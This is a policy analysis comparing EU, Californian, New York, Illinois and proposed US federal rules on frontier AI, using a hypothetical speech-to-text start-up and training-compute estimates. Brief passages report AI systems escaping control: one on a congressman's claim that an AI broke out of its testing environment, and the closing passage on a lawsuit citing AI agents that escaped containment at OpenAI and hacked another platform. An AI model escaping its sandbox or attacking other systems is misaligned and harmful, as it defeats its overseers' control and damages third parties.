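The EU's AI Act covers models trained with far less computation. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term close in meaning to foundation models, and places the duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. The Act gives no compute figure for what counts as general-purpose, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, set one in guidelines of July 2025. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

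At the chip price assumed for the speech-to-text start-up, and with the chips always running at full speed, 10^23 operations would cost about $180,000, 10^25 about $18 million and 10^26 about $180 million. An ordinary start-up could afford the $180,000, and the speech-to-text company's own run would cost about half that.

However, the lower figure is only indicative. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model above it is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The generality requirement therefore protects small companies more in Europe than in the United States, where the compute figure alone exempts nearly all of them.

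The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need to use the model properly, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

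Above 10^25 operations, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open-source providers lose their exemption at this level. The threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

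By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, Rijo reports. GPT-4 was the first. Far fewer models have passed the American threshold. Epoch estimates that Llama 3 70B, a widely used open-weight model, falls just under the European one.

Unlike the American state laws, the AI Act has no size tier for these duties. A firm with ten employees that trained a model above 10^25 operations would have the same basic legal obligations as Google. Small providers are also subject to the penalties, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small firm the maximum would be €15 million, which could exceed its entire revenue. A regulator would have to keep the fine proportionate, but a frontier developer with little revenue does not face that possible penalty in California.

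The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties depend on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants, so they can apply to a start-up whose model is far below both compute figures.

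### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a US House bill that would set a single national standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

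The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begins with the same test as the state laws: a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications. It then divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI development spending. A large developer, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. Training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation all count as development spending, so spending on safety testing brings a company closer to the next tier.

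The revenue threshold for a large developer is about $17 million a year, one thirtieth of California's. That would be low on its own, but the spending test excludes any company that spends less than about $333 million a year on AI development. These invented cases show how the two approaches can classify the same developer quite differently. Each company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and "basic" means that only the duties common to all frontier developers apply.

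| Developer | Tier in California | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in annual revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years | Basic | Large |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years | Basic | Basic |
| Retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years | Large | Basic |
| Technology company with $10 billion in annual revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years | Large | Very large |

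The start-up would face heavier duties under the federal bill than in California. A $1 million audit would equal 2.5 percent of its annual revenue but only 0.2 percent of its annual spending on AI development, a small burden next to the cost of competing at the frontier. In the second, odder case, a laboratory that spends billions without selling anything stays in the lowest tier, because a developer must pass both tests to move up.

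The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it, and register with the department. Very large developers would additionally need an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the department, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough and report at least every six months. The department could also temporarily restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

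The federal bill is stricter than the state laws in two ways for a small company that reaches the frontier. First, its general penalty, up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, applies to every frontier developer, while the state laws reserve their civil penalties for large ones. Second, it defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Any loss of control of a model would count under the bill. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though an incident in which a model deceives its developer may count on other grounds. When the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, gave an example of what she wanted disclosed. She said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER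 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, said in the same release that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. Under the bill's text, that is true of start-ups that train smaller models, but a start-up that trains its own frontier model would have at least the basic duties from the beginning.

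The bill would also displace much of the existing state law by barring states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is meant to displace. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so a start-up selling an AI product might have to follow different rules in different states.

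The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute essay, reports that members of the next Congress have shown an appetite for stricter regulation, but notes that any bill would have to survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation.

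The table lists the coverage tests and the duties of companies that fall below the compute threshold or the size tier. It leaves out laws on particular uses of AI, which may apply to any of these companies.

| Instrument | Compute figure | Size test | What a company below the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Below the compute figure: nothing. Above it but below the size tier: basic model report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
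| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Below the compute figure: nothing. Above it but below the size tier: basic model report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Below the compute figure: nothing. Above it but below the size tier: basic model report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection |
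| EU AI Act, model duties in force since August 2025 | More than 10^23 (indicative) for general-purpose models; more than 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Below 10^23: usually nothing. Between the figures, if the model is general-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | More than 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | Below the compute figure: nothing. Above it but below the large tier: model report, incident reports within 72 hours |
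| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | None for the company, but over $100 million in training cost | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | No reports on its models |

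## A speech-to-text company tested against the rules

The hypothetical speech-to-text start-up, which rents 64 chips for four weeks, stays below every compute threshold in these laws. Its numbers need checking against real speech models. The best documented is Whisper, OpenAI's family of open-weight speech recognition models.

### How much compute a speech recogniser takes

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and accompanying transcripts from the internet. The largest version had 1.55 billion parameters. The paper gives enough detail to estimate its training compute with the rule C = 6 × N × D.

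The hard part is calculating D, because audio does not come divided into words. Whisper works on 30-second segments. It measures the sound every 10 milliseconds and then halves the number of steps, which leaves 1,500 positions per segment. The model handles each position much as a language model handles a token. Training took 2^20 (about a million) updates of 256 segments each, or about 268 million segments, counting repeats.

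D = (2.68 × 10^8) × 1,500 ≈ 4.0 × 10^11

C = 6 × (1.55 × 10^9) × (4.0 × 10^11) ≈ 3.7 × 10^21

This figure is rough because it treats every parameter as processing all the audio, although about half of them produce the text instead, and it leaves out the text tokens.

*Compute-intensive models*, a public database of training estimates, puts the original Whisper at 4.65 × 10^22 operations, about twelve times the rule-of-thumb figure. OpenAI later retrained the largest model with 2.5 times as many passes over the data, but that would raise the rule-of-thumb figure only to about 9 × 10^21. The two estimates place Whisper 2 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) below 10^25 operations and 3 to 4.5 below 10^26.

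Whisper v3, released in November 2023, has the same number of parameters but was trained on far more data, 5 million hours, which it went through twice. The database scales its earlier estimate up to 2.7 × 10^23, while the rule of thumb gives about 1.7 × 10^22. These figures fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow companies a 30 percent margin of error in such estimates. A developer with its own training records should be able to stay within that margin, but an outsider often can't.

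Newer speech models are in the same range. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports that training a 3.8-billion-parameter model took about 3.8 × 10^22 operations and a week on 512 of Google's chips. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) reports 1.3 × 10^22 operations for SODA, a 4-billion-parameter model that handles speech and text together.

A recogniser built on an existing language model is harder to assess. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes one that joins a language model of 1.7 billion parameters to an audio component of 0.3 billion. Its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens of audio, images and text, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. But the language model had already been trained. The Commission's guidelines list an unnamed language model of the same size that took 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train,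 and if Qwen's took as many, the total is about 4 × 10^23.

| Model | Training compute | Times more needed to reach 10^25 | Times more needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's own model, with chips at half their rated speed | 2.4 × 10^22 | 410 | 4,100 |
| Whisper (2022), rule of thumb | 3.7 × 10^21 | 2,700 | 27,000 |
| Whisper (2022), database | 4.65 × 10^22 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Whisper v3 (2023), rule of thumb | 1.7 × 10^22 | 600 | 6,000 |
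| Whisper v3 (2023), database | 2.7 × 10^23 | 37 | 370 |
| Speech-language model with 3.8 billion parameters (2025) | 3.8 × 10^22 | 260 | 2,600 |
| SODA (2026) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 770 | 7,700 |
| Qwen3-ASR (2026), with an assumed figure for its language model | 4 × 10^23 | 25 | 250 |

Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and the Commission assumes half speed in its examples. At that rate, the start-up's 64 chips would need more than 300 years to reach 10^26 operations.

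### The generality requirement

A company could one day train a speech recogniser with far more compute than any in the table. That alone would not bring the company under these laws, because they cover only general-purpose models.

The European Commission's guidelines address this case. A speech recogniser trained with 10^24 operations meets the indicative test because it exceeds 10^23 operations and generates text. The Commission included models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which usually lets them do more things. But if the recogniser can only transcribe speech competently, the Commission does not consider it a general-purpose model. It draws the same conclusion about models trained with as many operations that only read text aloud, sharpen images or generate music. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather does not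 meet the indicative test, because it generates neither language nor pictures.

The start-up could therefore use about 40 times as much compute as its four-week run would take and still sell its transcription model in Europe without the duties of a general-purpose provider. However, the exception also works in the other direction, so a model trained with less than 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This poses little risk to a company that only transcribes, because the Act's own definition requires "significant generality".

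Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model by three conditions: broad data, generality of output and adaptability. Whisper arguably meets the first, because the recordings it was trained on cover 97 languages and many kinds of speaker, setting and equipment. It would be unlikely to meet the other two, because its tasks are all closely related. It transcribes speech, translates it into English, identifies the language and detects whether anyone is speaking.

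### A speech model that also answers questions

Many developers now build speech recognisers from general language models, which makes it harder to tell a narrow model from a general one. Qwen3-ASR began with general training in audio, images and text. Its developers then trained it to do nothing but transcribe and to ignore instructions in the prompt, partly so that nobody could use them to divert it from its task. Since the Commission looks at what a model can competently do, Qwen3-ASR seems narrow despite its general training.

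Related models are harder to classify. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, presents five variants of a newer speech model. Four produce transcripts, and one of those four also marks who spoke when. The fifth, called Next, can also describe music and background noise, find when a particular sound occurs and answer open-ended questions about a recording. The developer could argue that all of these are forms of listening. A regulator could reply that describing music and answering questions about a meeting are distinct tasks. The Commission's examples do not settle this, because they include nothing between a pure transcriber and a language model trained on broad text.

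Suppose the start-up wants to sell a meeting assistant that transcribes a discussion, answers questions about it and drafts the follow-up emails. If it trains one model to do all this, it can no longer rely on the model being narrow. The US rules still don't apply, because the model is thousands of times too small. In Europe, whether the rules apply now depends mainly on whether the model's training compute exceeds the 10^23 figure. SODA and the speech-language model of 2025 were both below it, so the start-up could build a model on their scale and probably stay outside the rules.

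Training a model with 10^23 operations would cost about $360,000 in chip rental, with the chips running at half their peak speed. If the company went above that amount, it would have to meet the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, but not the heavier ones for systemic risk. Here, a law that regulates models rather than their uses could plausibly add to a small company's costs.

### Calling a frontier model through an interface

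Instead of training a model, the start-up might send its customers' recordings to a large general model over the internet. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, recognises speech among many other tasks. The database lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25, a speculative figure inferred from test scores. That amount would place GPT-4o above the European threshold and below the American one.

Even if the model were above both thresholds, the start-up would have no frontier duties in the United States, because it did not train the model. In Europe, a model's provider is the company that develops it and first makes it available there. The start-up may be the provider of an AI system, which is the Act's term for a finished product. Its duties would then depend on what the product is for.

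Some developers may clearly prohibit customers from distributing or using their model in the EU. If the start-up builds such a model into its product and sells it there anyway, the Commission regards the start-up as the model's provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a company with a handful of employees would then have the full systemic-risk duties. The start-up can avoid this by reading the developer's terms and choosing another model if they exclude the EU.

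### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

A company can get its own model without paying for a full training run by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found that almost half of the models it had identified as trained with more than 10^23 operations had downloadable weights, and that most of these took less than 10^24. A few open-weight models took much more, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the European threshold for systemic risk.

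Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The start-up's chips could perform at most 1/260 of that in four weeks. Even 14 percent, the top of Heim and Koessler's range for fine-tuning, is well below a third.

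If the start-up can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The European Commission expects that few companies exceed these limits today but that more will as they put more compute into modifications.

A small company is more likely to cross the one-third threshold with a small model. If the original took 10^23 operations to train, the start-up's 64 chips would pass a third of that in less than six weeks at half speed. The Commission defends using a fraction by arguing that modifying a small model also takes less compute. The start-up's duties would be fairly light, because its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need only cover the modification. They would be much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the start-up would also take on the duties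 for such models. A start-up that turned a general model into a pure transcriber could argue that the result was no longer general-purpose.

The FRONTIER Act adds to the original training run any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", rather than using a fraction. The U.S. House text is unclear on whether the original run counts if a different company carried it out.

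Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, which would cost about $36 million if the chips ran at full speed. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If both amounts count, the second company is a frontier developer, although it supplied less than a fifth of the compute. If each company counts only its own operations, neither is a frontier developer, and the law makes nobody responsible for a model above the threshold.

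The question would matter even more to a start-up that fine-tuned a model already above 10^26. If the original run counts, an afternoon of fine-tuning could make the start-up a frontier developer. California's law refers to the company's own computing, which suggests that the original run doesn't count. The federal bill is less explicit. It covers a company that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which probably also means the company's own computing. The bill would have the Commerce Department set criteria for a "substantial modification", but it defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which doesn't settle whose computing counts.

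### Models with several developers

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that such questions will become more common as companies remix each other's models. Their example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to make its open model V3 write out its reasoning. It then selected about a million of these written-out solutions and used them to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Training one model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation.

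Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the written-out solutions cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development cost close to $1 billion. The first estimate may be too low. If the solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, the run would have taken about 2 × 10^21 operations and cost about $3,700 at the chip price used for the start-up. Even then, the highest estimate would be hundreds of thousands of times the lowest, so a law with a $100 million limit on training cost would have to specify which of these costs to count.

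The example is a good argument against thresholds based on the cost of a model, such as the one in SB 1047, and Appenzeller and Perault use it to argue for revenue thresholds. It is a weaker argument against the laws now in force. Training Llama 3 70B took just under 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning added well under a thousandth of that. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but it counts only what a company and its affiliates have spent, so Meta's costs would not count toward the total for a start-up that downloads Llama.

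The Commission has also answered part of the question for its 10^25 threshold. A developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model it distills from. It must count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it generates but discards.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would make developers count the cost and compute of abandoned versions of a model and of training a larger model for distillation, because a developer could otherwise move much of its spending into whatever activity the law left out. They would exclude open models and data that the developer got free from someone else, since anyone can already use them and it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them.

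This approach would protect the start-up in almost every case, but two companies could exploit it by dividing a large training run between them. Casper and colleagues would therefore treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. They also suggest that a developer should still count an open model it released within, for example, the previous six months. Two companies working independently could still produce a model above the threshold without either being covered. For open models that already exceed the threshold, regulators might set a separate limit on further development, as SB 1047 would have done.

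### Laws that apply whatever the compute

A company that only transcribes speech has no duties under any of these frontier laws. Other laws still govern the voice recordings it handles, however small its model is. OpenAI's *Model card* for Whisper warns against transcribing people without their consent and against relying on the model for high-risk decisions. A start-up that ignores this advice may also break the law.

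Privacy law applies first. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, which has no general exemption for small companies. The start-up must meet the GDPR's general duties and also agree written terms with the businesses whose meetings it transcribes. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not cover most small companies. It applies to businesses with more than about $25 million in annual revenue, adjusted for inflation, and to smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale. A start-up that transcribes medical consultations for American hospitals must comply with the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, whatever its revenue.

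Adding features can make a start-up subject to laws on biometric data. Alibaba's speech models can label the voices in a recording as different speakers without knowing who they are. If the start-up also stored a profile of each voice to recognise the same person at the next meeting, the GDPR would usually require that person's explicit consent. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. A start-up that negligently failed to get releases from 10,000 people in Illinois could owe $10 million.

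The start-up also has to consider whether its customers can legally record a conversation. US federal law generally requires the consent of only one participant. California requires everyone's consent for a confidential conversation and allows people to sue for $5,000 per violation. The customer who records the call may bear most of the responsibility, but a company whose software joins the call and keeps the audio can also face claims.

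Whether the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply depends on what customers do with the transcript. Transcribing a job interview is probably a narrow procedural task, which the Act does not treat as high-risk. Before selling a product that also ranked the applicants, the start-up would need a risk management system, technical documentation, provisions for human oversight and an assessment that the product met the Act's requirements. These duties now begin in December 2027. The Act already prohibits software that infers employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

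Much of a new speech company's legal burden may come from laws of this kind. A start-up would probably pay less for GDPR compliance than the $1.7 million reported in surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, but even a tenth of that would be about twice what this company spends on training its model. Regulating uses instead of models, as IBM prefers and as Appenzeller and Perault do too, would therefore spare small companies this burden only if the law exempted them.

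## From reporting duties to a training ban: what the rule requires above the line

A legislature regulating frontier AI has to decide where to draw the line and what a company above it must do. These are separate choices, and a strict rule is not necessarily harder on small companies than a mild one. Suppose a law required a $1 million audit of every model trained with more than 10^22 operations. The speech-to-text start-up, whose training run takes about 2.4 × 10^22, would have to pay for an audit costing many times as much as the training itself. If the law instead banned all training above 10^26 operations, it would be far stricter, but the start-up would have no duty under it because that threshold is more than 4,000 times the size of its run.

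### Published frameworks and audits

The mildest proposals have no legal force. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and deployment. The accord sets no compulsory timetable or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

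California makes a similar promise binding. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but it largely decides how demanding the framework is. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Google's duty would become stricter, while a company below 10^26 operations would not be affected.

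Audits vary in the same way. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has done what it promised. The licensed verifier that the FRONTIER Act would require for very large developers has the harder job of judging whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, so it matters who pays them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks behind them. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. A thorough audit probably costs more than a lenient one, but with a high line, only companies that can afford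 a frontier training run have to pay for it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold for harm is similar to California's, and the danger must be present or impending.

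The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

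The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal that court's decision. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's general penalty, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

The bill requires audits only of larger developers, but this power applies to every frontier developer. If a final order followed a provisional one, a young company whose only product is a frontier model could lose it for 135 days, while Google would still have its other businesses.

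An order could also hurt companies that have no duties under the bill. Suppose the speech-to-text start-up had built its product on the suspended model and spent $2 million a year. If it could not switch to another model, it would spend about $740,000 on salaries and other expenses over 135 days without sales. A company that only transcribes speech has many models to choose from, so a few days of disruption is more likely.

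### The court order in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would also let the government stop a model, but only through a court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary, observes that no AI incident made public so far would have met these conditions.

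To obtain a blocking order, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public.

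Safety advocates objected strongly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a model than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law displacing many state rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act,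 including better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse by applying a meaningful standard. He added that courts should still be able to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The damage figures came from California law, and Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also promised to revise the wording on state law.

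Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety. In an ordinary industry a court can weigh harms against benefits, but some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He therefore wanted the government to "take it down first" and argue afterwards, with the developer able to get to court quickly. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. Under the Act, a developer loses weeks of business if the Secretary is wrong, whereas under Anthropic's draft a dangerous model could stay in use while the court considers the petition.

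Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the rival bill, since both would make a single procedure the only way for federal officials to block a frontier model on these grounds. Calvin's point about the one-sided test is weaker than it sounds, because the government would already have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

This dispute matters a great deal for safety but has little effect on entry below the frontier. Anthropic based the draft on its June 2026 framework, which would cover only companies that had trained a model above 10^25 operations and also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The speech-to-text company's own model would fall outside whichever stopping procedure Congress chose.

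### A licence before training

An emergency order interrupts a developer that is otherwise free to act, while a licensing rule requires the developer to get a regulator's approval first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this "approval regulation" and describes three points at which it could apply: before training, before a developer publishes a model's parameters, and before it gives customers access through a programming interface.

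Proposals for staged approval borrow from other industries. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. A drug company goes through several stages of research before the Food and Drug Administration reviews its product. A nuclear company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. An AI developer might similarly have to explain before training how it would keep a model safe, and then show the results before release.

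Waiting for a licence can be expensive even for a rich developer. At the $2 chip price used earlier and half the chips' rated speed, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $360 million. If the run was due to take three months, each month of delay with the chips reserved and idle would add $120 million. The claim that such costs favour established companies applies to entry at the frontier. Companies below the frontier are affected by which models need a licence and how quickly a harmless model can leave the licensing system.

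The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a broad definition with an exemption for harmless systems. Its first outline, in 2023, counted a model as frontier AI if it was trained on more than a trillion tokens, among other criteria. Critics replied that this would include Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with more than 3,000 versions on the website Hugging Face, and that the government could then shut down any of them. The center answered that the definition set the limits of the regulator's authority, and that the regulator would restrict far fewer models than the definition covered. It wanted a wide margin because nobody can predict a model's capabilities exactly before training. Even so, it dropped the token criterion.

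The critics were right about the training-data criterion. Qwen3-ASR only transcribes speech, yet its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens. A count of training data alone would have placed it above the line, although training it took far fewer than 10^25 operations.

The center later replaced the single category with tiers in its 2024 model bill, which sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised. Developers in the lowest tier could carry on as before, those in the next would have to register and report test results, and only those in the upper tiers would need a permit. A developer whose system technically met the definition but was plainly harmless could use a short form to apply for a fast-track exemption. The center gave self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation engines as examples of such systems.

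A transcription model would be a good candidate for the fast track if it ever needed one. But an exemption that a company must apply for offers less protection than a threshold it never reaches. If the start-up spends $2 million a year, each week of waiting costs it about $38,000, almost half its training bill. A deadline after which the exemption took effect automatically would limit that cost. Without one, the wait would depend on how many applications the office received and how many people it had to read them.

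Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive most constitutional challenges in the United States if Congress passes a law to authorise it. They see slow administrative procedure as the greater obstacle, because agencies may take longer to write rules than developers take to produce new models.

### What the pause proposals would halt

Under a pause, developers cannot get a licence, at least for a time. Proposals for a pause differ widely in what they would stop, even when their supporters describe them in the same words.

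The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter did not specify a compute threshold or any other way to measure power. The institute said it was not seeking a pause in AI development generally, and it encouraged developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate.

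PauseAI, a campaign group, would forbid the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 until their safety could be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. The third criterion now covers far more models than it did in 2023, because developers have since outperformed GPT-4 with much less compute. A company training a modest general model could therefore be subject to the pause because of the model's capabilities alone.

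In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Read literally, the prohibition would permit everything short of superintelligence, including today's frontier models. But a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so a government would need some other measure to enforce the prohibition.

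*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring by the countries in the agreement, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI acknowledges in the draft that several models near the frontier were only slightly above this limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The ban would prevent any company from training another model on that scale.

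The fifth proposal comes from a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. It alleges that the defendants cannot reliably control their systems, and cites an incident in July in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform.

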